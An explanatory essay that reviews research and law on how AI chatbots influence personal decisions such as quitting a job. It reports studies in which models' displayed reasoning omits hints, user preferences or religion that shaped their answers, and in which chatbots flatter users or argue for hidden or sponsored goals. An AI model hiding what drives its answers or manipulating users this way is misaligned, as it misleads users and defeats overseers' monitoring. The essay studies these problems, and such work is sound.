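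A label should matter even less in a chatbot, because users already know they are talking to an AI. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 UK adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Opinions moved by 12.6 points without a label and 13.1 with a prominent one. At least 98% of people in every group knew they had talked to an AI, and 29.5% of those shown no label wrongly remembered seeing one.

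Knowing that the adviser is an AI might even encourage people to ask for verdicts. In the 520-person experiment by Cheng and colleagues, people discussed a decision they were unsure about. These "oracle requests" made up 20.0% of messages to partners labelled as AI and 11.1% of messages to partners presented as human.

However, every partner was really an LLM, and the researchers had instructed the "human" ones to role-play a participant. The partners therefore differed in behaviour as well as in label. If one partner chats about its own last job and another offers an organised analysis, the employee might ask the second for a decision regardless of its label.

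To reduce this problem, Cheng and colleagues also looked at only each participant's second message, which followed a single reply from the partner. The gap remained, at 16.9% versus 7.9%, but even one reply can affect what the participant asks next. A cleaner test would give people identical replies under both labels.

### Showing the AI's reasoning

Many current models write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A user who reads it might spot a false assumption or a consideration that should not have counted.

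This works only if the text includes what drove the answer. Suppose the chatbot can read the employee's saved notes, and in one the employee wrote, "I have to get out of this place." In its reasoning, the chatbot compares the start-up's eighteen months of funding with the employee's eight months of savings and concludes that the risk is manageable. If the employee had praised the insurance company in that note instead, the same model might have called eight months of savings too little. The note would then have decided the answer without appearing in the reasoning, and the employee couldn't tell from checking the figures that the model would have used them to argue the opposite.

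*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) found a case like this in simulated loan decisions. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 pairs of applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. In one pair, the model rejected the first applicant, citing their debts, but approved the second, treating the same debts as acceptable. Overall, it approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. When religion changed the decision, the model cited it only 12.4% of the time. But the researchers kept only influences that models rarely mention, so this doesn't show how often reasoning leaves out something important.

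To estimate that, researchers give a model a multiple-choice question with and without a hint pointing to one answer. If the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in a 2025 Anthropic study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so the length of an explanation is not evidence that it is complete.

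Young ran a similar test on 12 models whose weights are public, including DeepSeek-R1. The rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and averaged 53.9% for hints designed to trigger sycophancy. These rates depend partly on the grading, since three ways of classifying the same cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers, so someone who read only the answer would usually have missed it.

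Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, tested a situation closer to the example of the employee's notes. They gave 15 models evidence of a user's political, ethical or other leanings, taken from sources such as emails, personal notes and browsing history, and checked whether the models' reasoning recorded a decision to fit the answer to those leanings. All 15 models recorded this less often when the evidence came through a software tool than when it was in the user's message. They also recorded it less often when they had to infer the preference than when the text stated it. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably make them record it more often.

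In some of those omissions, there may have been no tailoring to report. Each question had two sides, and answers matched the user's leaning only about half the time, so some matches were probably coincidences. Still, the results suggest that displayed reasoning may be least complete when a chatbot draws on stored information about the user.

A reason can be good even if it did not produce the answer. If the start-up really has enough money for eighteen months, the employee should take that into account, whatever led the model to mention it. But the employee can't tell from the reasoning whether the model would have given the same advice to someone with different wishes.

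Nor is it clear that reading the reasoning helps people catch mistakes. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave 125 people difficult science and maths problems with an AI's answers, half of them wrong. The participants had studied these subjects at school but mostly could not solve the problems themselves. Each of five groups saw something different alongside the answers. The researchers report how many right answers people accepted, and the figures for wrong answers follow from their accuracy rates:

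| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| Full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that full reasoning makes people accept answers whether or not they are correct. In their data, people who read the full reasoning were much more likely to accept right answers but hardly more likely to accept wrong ones. They still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. Reading a summary of the reasoning, which is what OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show their users, made little difference to how often people accepted either kind of answer. Showing people arguments on both sides looks more promising. It lowered acceptance of wrong answers by six points, but with only 25 people per group, that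 could be chance.

### Stating uncertainty

Telling users when a chatbot's answer is uncertain could lead them to rely on it less. This helps only if users pay attention to the stated confidence and it matches how often the chatbot is right.

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, found that models of the time seldom expressed uncertainty, even when they were wrong. When the researchers prompted models to state their confidence, an average of 47% of the confident answers were wrong. In experiments, participants relied heavily on answers whether or not the wording expressed certainty. So a chatbot doesn't have to claim to be certain for people to trust it, though an explicit "I'm not sure" may still make them more cautious.

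The error rate is weak evidence about today's models, but the researchers also identified a cause that may persist. In the data used for preference training, people tended to prefer answers that did not express uncertainty. Training on such ratings could make a chatbot sound surer than it should.

Accurate confidence scores may not be enough to protect users either. Palod and colleagues cite earlier research on other AI systems in which confidence scores brought people's trust closer to the system's reliability but did not improve their decisions. Someone who knows that an adviser is right 70% of the time still doesn't know whether a particular piece of advice is right.

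A confidence figure makes sense for only part of the employee's question. "I'm 70% sure the start-up will last two years" is a forecast, and if the chatbot judges its own confidence well, about 70% of forecasts made with that confidence should come true. A figure attached to "you should quit" can't be tested this way, because nobody has a record of which resignations were correct. The chatbot would be more useful if it said which of its forecasts are uncertain and which part of the choice depends on how much the employee minds being bored.

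If an employee reads "it depends", that answer may also reflect how they worded the question as much as the start-up itself. Zhang and colleagues found that stating the same odds as a chance of failure can change the answer to "no".

### Disclosing who has an interest in the answer

People may discount advice if they know someone is paying for it. This now matters for chatbots because OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. Adults on the free plan and the low-cost Go plan can see them. By August, OpenAI had launched ads in the UK, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea.

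OpenAI says in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) that it labels ads as sponsored, keeps them visually separate from answers and does not let them influence what ChatGPT writes. It chooses ads using the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and their earlier responses to ads. Users can find out why they are seeing an ad and turn off personalisation. *Advertising in AI Chatbots*, from the advertising industry body NAI, includes a screenshot from May in which a line beneath an ad tells users that ads don't influence the answers.

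OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026), updated on 20 November, ban ads in conversations involving relationship distress, serious financial hardship or unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT. They also ban ads for individual jobs, but allow ads for job platforms. An employee who is merely bored could therefore ask whether to quit and see an ad for a job site below the answer. OpenAI may change these rules again. *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) reports four changes between March and August.

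Schwartz (2026) reports in *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads For Sponsored Agents* that OpenAI is also testing ads that open a conversation with a chatbot sponsored by a business. The business then has a stake in the whole conversation. Ads are moving into Google's Gemini too, according to The Media Online's *Advertising is coming to AI chatbots* (2026). Anthropic decided in early 2026 to keep ads out of conversations with Claude and promoted the decision in Super Bowl commercials, according to the newsletter article *ChatGPT begins testing ads while keeping answers independent and conversations private*.

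Users mostly have to take OpenAI's word that ads do not affect the answers. Outsiders can more easily check who sees the ads. One team collected 3,602 ads using 91 simulated ChatGPT accounts, according to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. The odds of an account getting ads fell by about 2% for every extra $1,000 of simulated household income. If ads influence people's choices, people with less money will be more exposed to that influence.

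The shopping experiment in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* suggests that stopping a chatbot from arguing for sponsored products protects users more than labelling the products does. When a chatbot argued for sponsored books without saying they were sponsored, 61.2% of participants chose one. Adding a warning and clear "Sponsored" labels lowered this to 55.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. When the chatbot listed the sponsored books first but described them neutrally, 26.8% chose one, close to the 22.4% who did so using an ordinary search engine and the 20% expected from random choice.

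Participants who saw the labels also struggled to tell which books the chatbot had promoted, scoring only 35% on average when asked to identify them. At the end, everyone could swap their book for a dollar, and could reconsider after the researchers revealed which books were sponsored. The share who kept their book then fell by about 5 percentage points, and it fell just as much among people who had seen the labels.

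Telling people the chatbot's goal worked much better in the policy experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr. A third group saw the AI label and a card quoting the chatbot's instructions, which told it what position to argue for and to hide its goal. Their opinions moved by 6.3 points, about half as much as the other groups' did. They argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative. They didn't cut it short, so the smaller effect was not simply due to hearing fewer arguments.

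The card may have worked better than the warning about books because it told people that the chatbot had been ordered to hide its goal, which gave them a reason to distrust the chatbot and not just a particular product. But the researchers tested the card as a whole, so they can't tell which part mattered. People may also care less about who is promoting a book than about who is trying to change their politics.

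People can be less persuaded without being better protected. The chatbot had instructions to use facts and evidence, and the experiment doesn't show whether the card helped people tell its good arguments from its bad ones. A warning that made the employee dismiss accurate figures about the start-up would not help them.

The card also has no direct equivalent for the employee's chatbot, which has no secret instruction to promote resignations. If it leans towards agreeing with the employee, that probably comes from its training. A developer could tell users that its model takes their side more often than most people would, but neither experiment tested such a notice.

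### Showing users their own habits

People who do not realise how often they ask a chatbot to decide for them have little reason to stop. Cheng and colleagues gave each of the 52 people who had donated their chat histories a report on their own use. The report showed how often they had asked the AI what to think or do, how often they had asked for help working something out, and how the balance had changed over time, with examples from their messages.

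Most participants found the report accurate (5.9 out of 7 on average) and surprising (5.3). One wrote, "Am I taking away my own autonomy and giving it to ChatGPT?" But 25 thought they already used AI about the right amount, while 23 used it more than they wanted and four used it less than they wanted.

When asked what one change they would make, 19 of the 52 people said they would ask AI for fewer verdicts. Sixteen of them wanted to change how they made decisions, for instance by trusting their instincts more, and three wanted to change how they wrote to the AI. Seven others planned to use AI more. Only six people leaned towards wanting AI to tell them what to do, even though asking for a decision was the group's most common request.

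The researchers did not check whether anyone later changed their habits. They also had no comparison group to show how many people would have said the same without a report. The report described the two kinds of request as "Tell me what to think or do" and "Help me work it out myself", and few people would want to admit to preferring the first.

People who intend to rely less on AI may also fail to do so when a decision matters most. One donor said they tend to hand decisions to AI when they are stressed or facing a big choice, and want to work things out for themselves once life returns to normal. An employee could resolve to ask for fewer verdicts and still ask for one the night before the start-up's offer expires.

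### Which kinds of transparency change behaviour?

Only the card revealing the chatbot's instructions clearly reduced an AI's influence. AI labels had no detectable effect on persuasion, and "Sponsored" labels had little or no effect on what people chose. Showing an AI's reasoning can change which answers people accept, but there is little evidence that it helps them reject bad ones. The evidence does not yet show whether uncertainty statements or usage reports would change the choices people make about their own lives.

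The card may have worked because it gave people new information that applied directly to their conversation. An AI label only repeats what chatbot users already know. If a recruitment firm had set up the employee's chatbot to encourage resignations, a notice quoting that instruction would show the employee exactly which advice to question.

A notice disclosing a chatbot's instructions could lose its effect once people have seen many of them, as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out. It also depends on the company describing those instructions honestly, and a company that tells its chatbot to hide its purpose has an obvious reason to misrepresent them.

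## What would consent to being influenced require, and what does the law demand?

An employee can learn from a notice about a chatbot's goals how it might influence them without agreeing to that influence. Agreement can affect whether influence is wrongful. El-Sayed and colleagues point out that people willingly sign up for persuasion in areas such as weight management and educational coaching. If the employee hired a career coach to push them into applying for jobs, they would have little reason to complain when the coach did so. Consent might justify a chatbot's influence in the same way, if the employee had really given it.

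### The medical standard

Medicine has well-developed rules on consent. A doctor must give the patient the relevant information, and the patient must understand it, decide freely and be able to withdraw. In Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that doctors must tell patients about reasonable alternatives and material risks. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would care about it, or if the doctor should know that this patient would. The court added that doctors do not meet this duty by bombarding patients with technical detail or routinely collecting signatures on a form.

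By that standard, a developer should tell the employee anything that would affect how much weight they give the advice. That would seem to include the chatbot's tendency to praise a decision to stay as warmly as a decision to leave. A surgeon can often quote a complication rate, but nobody knows how often a chatbot's career advice leaves people worse off, and an honest notice would have to include that.

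The employee would also need to know what they could ask for instead of a verdict. In the study of oracle use by Cheng and colleagues, one donor wrote that asking AI for help working things out "never felt like an option". People who don't realise they could ask for the arguments on both sides have not really chosen to get a verdict.

Doctors sometimes check that patients understand a treatment by asking them to explain it in their own words. A chatbot could similarly ask the employee why its advice might be wrong. Few people would put up with this for every question, so it makes most sense for choices that are hard to reverse.

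People consent less freely when refusing would leave them worse off. Another donor wanted to use AI less but called it "kind of unavoidable" because of their work. If the employee could get advice only by letting the chatbot remember everything, their agreement would be weak evidence that they wanted this.

Withdrawing consent protects the employee mainly against future influence. They can delete the chatbot's record of the quarrel with their manager, but they have already read the chatbot's arguments. The right to withdraw has similar limits in medicine, where a patient can stop taking tablets but can't undo an operation.

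Accepting terms of service meets few of these conditions. The employee clicked "I agree" months before they thought of quitting, probably without reading the terms, and their only alternative was to go without the service. They can still close the account, but their click is almost no evidence of which kinds of influence they would accept.

### What a request for advice permits

An employee who asks "Should I quit?" agrees to hear an opinion, even an unwelcome one, and the reasons for it. It's less clear that they agree to be profiled. They described the quarrel in May because they were upset, not to help the chatbot work out which arguments would persuade them. Using the quarrel to judge whether the job suits them is close to what they asked for, but using it to choose the most effective wording isn't.

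Some people do want flattery or reassurance, such as someone who has already resigned and writes "tell me I did the right thing." But an employee who asks for an opinion on an offer wants to learn something about it, and they learn nothing from praise they would have received however good or bad the offer was. Even an employee who says "talk me into it" agrees only to a one-sided case, not to invented statistics, because they would still assume the figures were real. People also cannot consent to a goal that is hidden from them.

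The wording of a request also doesn't reliably show what people want. One donor said, "Right now I just type what comes to my head."

After the 52 donors had seen the reports on their own use, Cheng and colleagues asked how they would like AI to respond to subjective personal questions, on a scale from 1 (tell them what to do) to 7 (help them reach their own conclusion). Twenty-four wanted an equal balance, 22 leaned towards help in reaching their own conclusion and 6 leaned towards being told what to do. Since the donors had asked for a decision more often than for anything else, a chatbot that follows requests literally may give many of them more direction than they would choose on reflection.

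These answers don't establish what the donors wanted, because some may have given the answer that sounded more independent. People can also sincerely prefer to think for themselves in general and still want an immediate verdict on a particular decision.

### Practical ways to ask permission

A developer could let users choose between a verdict and help with thinking. Cheng and colleagues tested instructions that tell a model whether the user wants to work the matter out, get a fast answer or learn something lasting, and users could choose between such goals themselves. The 24 donors who wanted a balance would need a middle option, such as the case for each side followed by a recommendation. The employee might want a quick verdict on a phone contract but help with thinking about the start-up, so a choice made at the start of each conversation would be better evidence of consent than one setting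 for everything.

A chatbot could ask separately for permission to use what it remembers. Before advising on the start-up, it might write, "You told me about a quarrel with your manager in May. Should I take it into account?" The employee would see what the chatbot might use and could exclude it. This request is far more specific than a general memory switch, but it would also remind the employee of the quarrel, perhaps just as they were starting to feel better about the job.

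A chatbot could also ask before giving an unrequested opinion. If the employee only wants help with a resignation letter, the chatbot could ask, "Would you like my view on whether to resign?" The employee might guess from the question that the chatbot has doubts, but they could still decline to hear them. The chatbot should mention facts without asking if the employee would almost certainly want to know them, such as that resigning this week would cost them a bonus.

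Finally, users could set limits in advance. The donor who handed decisions to AI when stressed could, on a calm day, tell the chatbot never to give a yes-or-no answer about leaving a job.

The difficulty comes when the employee asks for a yes or no anyway. If the chatbot refuses, it denies them the right to change their mind, but if it answers at once, the limit achieves nothing. One compromise would be a delay, so that a change made at midnight took effect the next morning. That would protect the employee from a request made on a bad night, but if the start-up's offer expired at nine, the help they wanted could come too late.

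### When the persuader asks for the consent

A chatbot that can persuade the employee to resign may also be able to persuade them to consent to being influenced. After an hour of sympathetic conversation, few people would say no if the chatbot wrote, "I think I know what's really holding you back. Shall I tell you?"

Earlier trials give reason for concern, because people often approved of chatbots that affirmed them and even of chatbots with hidden goals. But those trials did not test whether a chatbot could talk people into changing their settings.

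Preference training could make this worse. If developers rewarded a model whenever users agreed to let it remember more or offer more opinions, the model could learn to use whatever wording produced the most agreement, even if no one intended to pressure users.

One remedy is to keep the AI adviser from requesting consent itself. People could write the request in advance, and the app could show everyone the same wording on a separate screen, with "no" as easy to choose as "yes". The company would still have an interest in the answer, so a regulator or another outside body might need to approve the wording.

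Consent is a weaker safeguard for minors. Doctors usually ask a parent, although English law lets children under 16 consent to treatment if they understand it well enough. A chatbot may not know the user's age, let alone how much the user understands. Asking a parent can also defeat the purpose, such as when a teenager wants advice on whether to tell their parents that they are gay. Ruling out flattery and hidden goals in conversations with minors would be safer than asking anyone to consent to them.

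Adults in crisis have the right to make their own decisions, but they may be unable to weigh a notice about a chatbot's memory or its tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In an emergency, doctors can give necessary treatment to a patient who cannot consent. By analogy, a chatbot could direct someone at risk of suicide to a crisis line without asking first, but this exception would not cover telling them to leave their partner.

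### The EU ban on manipulation

The European Union's AI Act contains a ban on harmful manipulation, in Article 5(1)(a). The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, first published in February 2025, set out four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Someone puts the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
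3. The techniques have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, leading them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. The result causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or to others.

A company that breaks the ban faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Because the penalties are severe, the European Commission wants authorities to interpret the ban narrowly.

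The Commission's description of an informed decision is close to the medical standard. People need to understand their options, the risks and benefits of each, and how the AI system might affect their behaviour. But companies don't have to make sure users understand this. The description matters only when an authority is deciding whether a technique impaired someone's choice.

The ban does not require intent, so it can cover flattery that nobody planned. The Commission notes that a model may learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or because they earn good ratings in training from human feedback. But manipulative behaviour that is "merely incidental" is not covered if the developer has taken appropriate precautions. Accidental falsehoods may also fall outside the ban if the developer has warned users and built in safeguards, and if the system is not meant for or used in sensitive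 areas such as health, education or elections.

The employee's case could go several ways:

| What the chatbot does | Does it use a technique the ban covers? | Did it impair an informed decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Pushes resignation on a recruitment firm's secret instructions | Probably | Probably, because the employee doesn't know whose interest the advice serves |
| Invents the "nine in ten" figure by accident | Perhaps not, if the developer took precautions | Yes, if the figure tipped the decision |
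| Praises whatever the employee already wants | Possibly, but not if this is incidental and the developer took precautions | Hard to show, because the employee might have resigned anyway |
| Gives an honest verdict with accurate reasons | No | No |

This is one reading of guidelines that do not bind the courts. The third row shows a weakness in the ban, which covers only decisions that people would not otherwise have made. The ban therefore fits an AI that changes someone's mind better than one that confirms a plan they already had.

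Even in the first row, an authority would have to find that significant harm was at least reasonably likely. The Commission suggests considering how severe, widespread, lasting and reversible the harm is, and how vulnerable the person is. Months of unemployment and lost savings might qualify. If the employee were likely to find a similar job soon, the same secret instructions might be lawful under this article.

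In one of the Commission's examples, a well-being chatbot exploits users' vulnerabilities to push them into dangerous habits, such as excessive exercise without rest or water. The chatbot would break the ban if some users could be expected to follow the advice and suffer serious harm, even if the developer did not intend that result.

Article 5(1)(b) also bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, again only if significant harm is at least reasonably likely. Authorities do not have to show that the system impaired an informed decision. The Commission counts everyone under 18 as a child and says temporary unemployment or heavy debt may qualify as a specific situation. Loneliness does not qualify, although exploiting it could still break the general ban. Article 5(1)(b) would therefore probably not protect the employee while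 they decide whether to quit, but it might after they lose the new job.

Consent has only a small role in these rules. According to *Recital 29* of the Act, the bans should not affect lawful psychological or other medical treatment that follows medical standards, such as those on explicit consent. Ordinary lawful advertising does not in itself count as manipulation.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, bans AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". The Act has no similar consent requirement for influencing someone's decisions.

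### What chatbots must disclose in the EU

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) of the AI Act has required providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI. The July amendments did not change this date. They gave providers of older systems until 2 December to add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content, but *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, confirms that this extension does not apply to the chatbot disclosure duty. The amendments also delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. In employment, those rules mainly cover tools for hiring and managing staff, not AI that an employee consults for advice.

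Providers don't have to tell people they are interacting with an AI when that is already obvious, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) limit this exception to cases with "almost no doubt". A chatbot open to the general public will usually need a notice, partly because children may use it. Disclosing this only in the terms and conditions is not enough.

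One prominent notice before the first conversation is usually enough. The European Commission expects reminders in riskier settings, such as financial, legal and health advice, AI companions and conversations with people in distress. It does not name career or relationship advice, but a provider might still need to remind the employee, because a question about start-up shares and savings is partly financial.

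The Commission says the notice should help people make informed decisions and avoid relying too much on AI. But the provider only has to tell people that they are talking to an AI, and does not have to mention that its model tends to agree with users. Experiments have found that labels identifying the speaker as an AI do not detectably reduce persuasion.

The rule goes further for AI agents, which can act on someone's behalf. The Commission says providers should design them to disclose whom they are acting for. If a recruitment firm's agent wrote to the employee about a vacancy, it should name the firm, but it would not have to reveal that the firm earns a fee when the employee resigns.

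Other EU laws fill some of the gaps. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, notes that data protection law already regulates manipulation based on personal data, and the Digital Services Act regulates manipulation on online platforms. Data protection law also covers what a chatbot remembers about the employee. But consent is only one of several legal grounds for using personal data, so a company does not always need separate permission for memory. Consumer law bans misleading practices likely to affect what people buy, even when they don't cause significant harm, but a decision to resign is not a purchase.

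### California, New York and the UK

California and New York have companion chatbot laws that aim mainly to prevent self-harm and to stop users mistaking a chatbot for a person. California's SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, with exceptions for uses such as customer service. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must make clear that it is an AI. Operators must also have a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm and for referring users at risk to crisis services. When operators know that a user is a minor, they must by default remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue.

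New York's law has applied since November 2025. It covers systems designed to simulate a lasting human-like relationship, including by remembering earlier conversations and asking unprompted questions about feelings. Operators must tell users of any age that they are not talking to a human, at the start and at least every three hours in a long conversation. They must also have a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm.

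The employee who has talked to the same chatbot most evenings since the spring might be using a companion chatbot under California's broad definition. New York's definition is harder to apply to a general-purpose assistant, because it depends on what the system's designers built it to do. Even if both laws applied, the chatbot could urge the employee to resign in every conversation, as long as its operator made the required disclosures and had a plan for users at risk.

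The UK has no general AI law. The Online Safety Act 2023 already covers some chatbots, such as those that search the web or let users share content with each other. In February 2026 the government said it would make all chatbot providers follow the Act's rules on illegal content. Those rules could apply to a chatbot that encourages suicide, but not to one that tells someone to take a job, because that advice is legal.

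An ordinary chatbot could therefore obey all of these laws and still influence the employee in ways they never agreed to. It could identify itself as an AI, give accurate figures and sincerely recommend the start-up. It would not have to ask whether the employee wanted a recommendation, or mention that it might have supported the opposite plan if they had worded the question differently.

Lawmakers have good reasons not to regulate every piece of advice. A regulator would struggle to decide whether "I would take the offer" was too strong, and companies that feared fines might tell their chatbots to refuse difficult questions, which would most hurt people with nobody else to ask. Lawmakers could more easily require settings that let users control verdicts and memory, because an inspector can check whether a setting exists and works without judging whether the employee should quit.

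## Can an AI be designed to help people decide for themselves?

The law leaves developers largely free to choose how a chatbot answers "Should I quit?" They could design it to make a recommendation, set out the considerations or ask questions. All of these replies can steer people, though withholding a recommendation seems to leave more of the decision to the user.

### Three replies to the same question

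A chatbot that gives a verdict with reasons might write to the employee:

> I would take the offer. The start-up has money for eighteen months, and your savings would cover another eight if it failed. You have been bored for a long time, and that is unlikely to change if you stay. I would leave the shares out when comparing the pay, because they may end up worthless.

The employee can check the figures, question the reasons and reject the advice. But the reply gives boredom more weight than salary without explaining why. It also assumes that the current job will stay dull, although the employee may know of a vacancy on another team. At least the steering is easy to notice, because the recommendation comes first.

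A chatbot that only lists considerations might write:

> There are good arguments on both sides. Going would give you more interesting work, new skills, more responsibility and a stake in something that could grow. Staying would give you a higher salary and more security. It depends on how much risk you are comfortable with.

Now the employee has to weigh the reasons. But the reply gives four reasons to go and only two to stay, and its last sentence presents the choice as a question of courage. An employee who hesitates because their partner dislikes the idea will find nothing about that in the reply. The reply also includes a claim that it is balanced, so the employee has less reason to look for bias.

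A chatbot that asks questions to draw out the employee's values might write:

> What do you miss most when you are bored at work? Can you think of a risk that you were glad you took? How would you feel if you were still in the same job in five years?

This leaves the most to the employee, who has to supply both the reasons and the conclusion. Their answers may include things the chatbot could not have known. Yet all three questions prompt thoughts that favour leaving. A question such as "What would you do if the start-up closed after a year?" would prompt very different ones. The reply also omits information about start-up shares that the employee may badly need.

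### How neutral help can still steer

Even the chatbots that Rahman and colleagues told never to recommend an option briefly shifted people's priorities towards their own interests. The comparison group, who only read a fixed summary, shifted less than half as far and in a different direction. A plain list may therefore steer people less than an open conversation, in which the model continually influences what is discussed and for how long. However, the conversations also took longer, which could account for some of the difference.

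Participants' opinions of the chatbots poorly predicted how much the chatbots influenced them. Participants rated the chatbots on seven qualities, including trustworthiness and intelligence. Together, these ratings explained only 7.5% of the variation in how far participants' values shifted, and even that could be due to chance.

Rahman and colleagues opened every conversation with the same message, which asked for the main things to weigh and did not reveal which way the participant leaned. The chatbot therefore had no initial opinion to agree with. The employee could take the same precaution.

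Chatbots that only ask questions can also influence how people think. *Reflecti-Mate* (Tarvirdians, Chandrasegaran and colleagues, 2026) tested two such chatbots on 128 people facing a major decision, such as whether to quit a job, have a child or end a relationship. Participants first wrote their thoughts alone, then answered a chatbot's questions for at least ten turns. Half used a simple version instructed to broaden and deepen their thinking by drawing on "head, heart, and gut".

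The other half used a version that kept a record of their thoughts. It sorted these into feelings and values, outside circumstances, and past experience, then calculated how much attention each category had received:

attention to a category = number of main thoughts + number of supporting details

Say the employee wrote three thoughts about money with two details each, one thought about boredom with no details, and nothing about earlier jobs. Outside circumstances would score 9, feelings 1 and past experience 0. The chatbot would then either ask about past experience or ask the employee to say more about being bored.

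The simple version drew out mainly analytical language, even from people who had started by writing about their emotions. The version with a record produced a more even mix, and 72% of its users agreed that its questions helped them integrate head, heart and gut, compared with 44% for the simple version. Both versions had the same goal, so developers can't assume that telling an AI to cover all sides will make its questions do so.

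The researchers inferred how people were thinking from their words, counting past-tense verbs, for example, as a sign of intuition. They did not ask anyone to reach a decision, so we don't know whether the more even mix led to better choices. That mix also reflects the designers' own view of good thinking. An employee who wants to decide on financial grounds alone might see questions about their feelings as a push in the wrong direction.

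One way to deal with this is to make the steering visible. *Why This and Not That?* (2026) describes a version of the same chatbot modified to explain itself before changing the subject. It might say to the employee, "You have written mostly about money. Do you recognise this pattern?" The employee could disagree, describe a different pattern and choose what to discuss next, although the chatbot would still decide which pattern to point out.

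One drawback of questions is that people may learn less from them. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts and Zhang, 2025) compared an AI that made recommendations in an investment task with one that responded to people's own written reasons. The AI that responded to their reasons fitted their thinking better and led to slightly better outcomes, but the one that made recommendations gave them more new insights for less effort.

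### Training a model to hold back its verdict

Researchers have been building chatbots that ask questions instead of answering them since at least 2023, when *Thinking Assistants* presented one that helps students and junior researchers choose a research direction. Ordinary models tend to give answers instead. Fonseca, Rodríguez-Carvajal and Calvo (2026), in *All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen*, had four models advise simulated people who had just learned that a relative had dementia. All four wrote more than the person they were advising and offered solutions before exploring the situation. Another test with simulated users, *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026), suggests that models are good at correcting immediate problems but less reliable at letting people reason for themselves.

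In their study of oracle use, Cheng and colleagues tried to change this behaviour. They call a reply oracular if it directly supplies an interpretation, a decision or a script. If someone asks whether to do a PhD, a chatbot can describe the programmes or encourage them to reflect without being oracular, but telling them to apply is oracular however good the evidence. An LLM classified the replies, and agreed with two human annotators almost as well as they agreed with each other.

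The simplest method was to tell the model what the user wanted. The researchers added one of three user goals to each request: to work the matter out themselves, to get an answer as quickly as possible, or to build lasting understanding. They tested seven models, from small ones that anyone can download to GPT-5.5. The goal of working the matter out consistently reduced oracular replies, while the goal of getting a fast answer increased them. The learning goal reduced them slightly in most models.

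Developers can't always know what a user wants, so in another version the model first chose one of the three goals itself. The three commercial models inferred that the user wanted a fast answer 47% to 58% of the time, compared with 0% to 8% for the small models. This may help explain why commercial models give so many verdicts. An employee who types "Should I quit?" may well want help thinking, but a model that treats the short question as a request for a fast answer will give a verdict.

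A vaguer instruction, which asked models to list the user's three most plausible long-term goals before replying, did not significantly reduce the share of oracular replies. Asking a model to consider the user's long-term interests does not seem to be enough.

The third method changed the models themselves through direct preference optimisation, a type of preference training that needs no separate reward model. The researchers collected 6,821 requests that had received oracular replies and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a less directive reply to each. Training then treated the new reply as the winner of every pair, using the same kind of formula that reward models use:

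chance that the new reply wins = 1 / (1 + e^-(β × (gain of new reply - gain of old reply)))

A reply's gain is the natural logarithm of how many times as likely the model is to produce it as before training. At the start both gains are zero, so the formula gives 50%. If training makes the new reply ten times as likely and the old one a tenth as likely, the result rises to 61% with the researchers' β of 0.1. Training keeps adjusting the model to move this figure closer to 100%, which makes less directive replies more common.

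The researchers could use this method only on the four small models, because the companies behind the commercial models do not release their weights. On 903 requests that had originally received oracular replies, the method reduced such replies about as much as the added instructions did. Developers therefore may not need to retrain a model to make it less directive, and users can switch off an instruction more easily.

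### What people prefer depends on the question

A reward model gave less directive replies lower scores, and the models whose behaviour changed most lost the most points. Cheng and colleagues note that the retrained models asked more clarifying questions, which may look less helpful at first. A reply that asks how the employee's partner feels about the start-up would therefore score lower than one that tells the employee to take the job, even if the question proved more useful. The scores alone can't show whether the replies got worse.

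The researchers then asked 198 people to compare the original replies with less directive ones from the retrained models. Each person judged ten pairs. When asked which reply they preferred, people chose the less directive one 46% of the time. When asked which they would prefer if they wanted to reason about the situation themselves and develop their own interpretation, they chose it 53.1% of the time.

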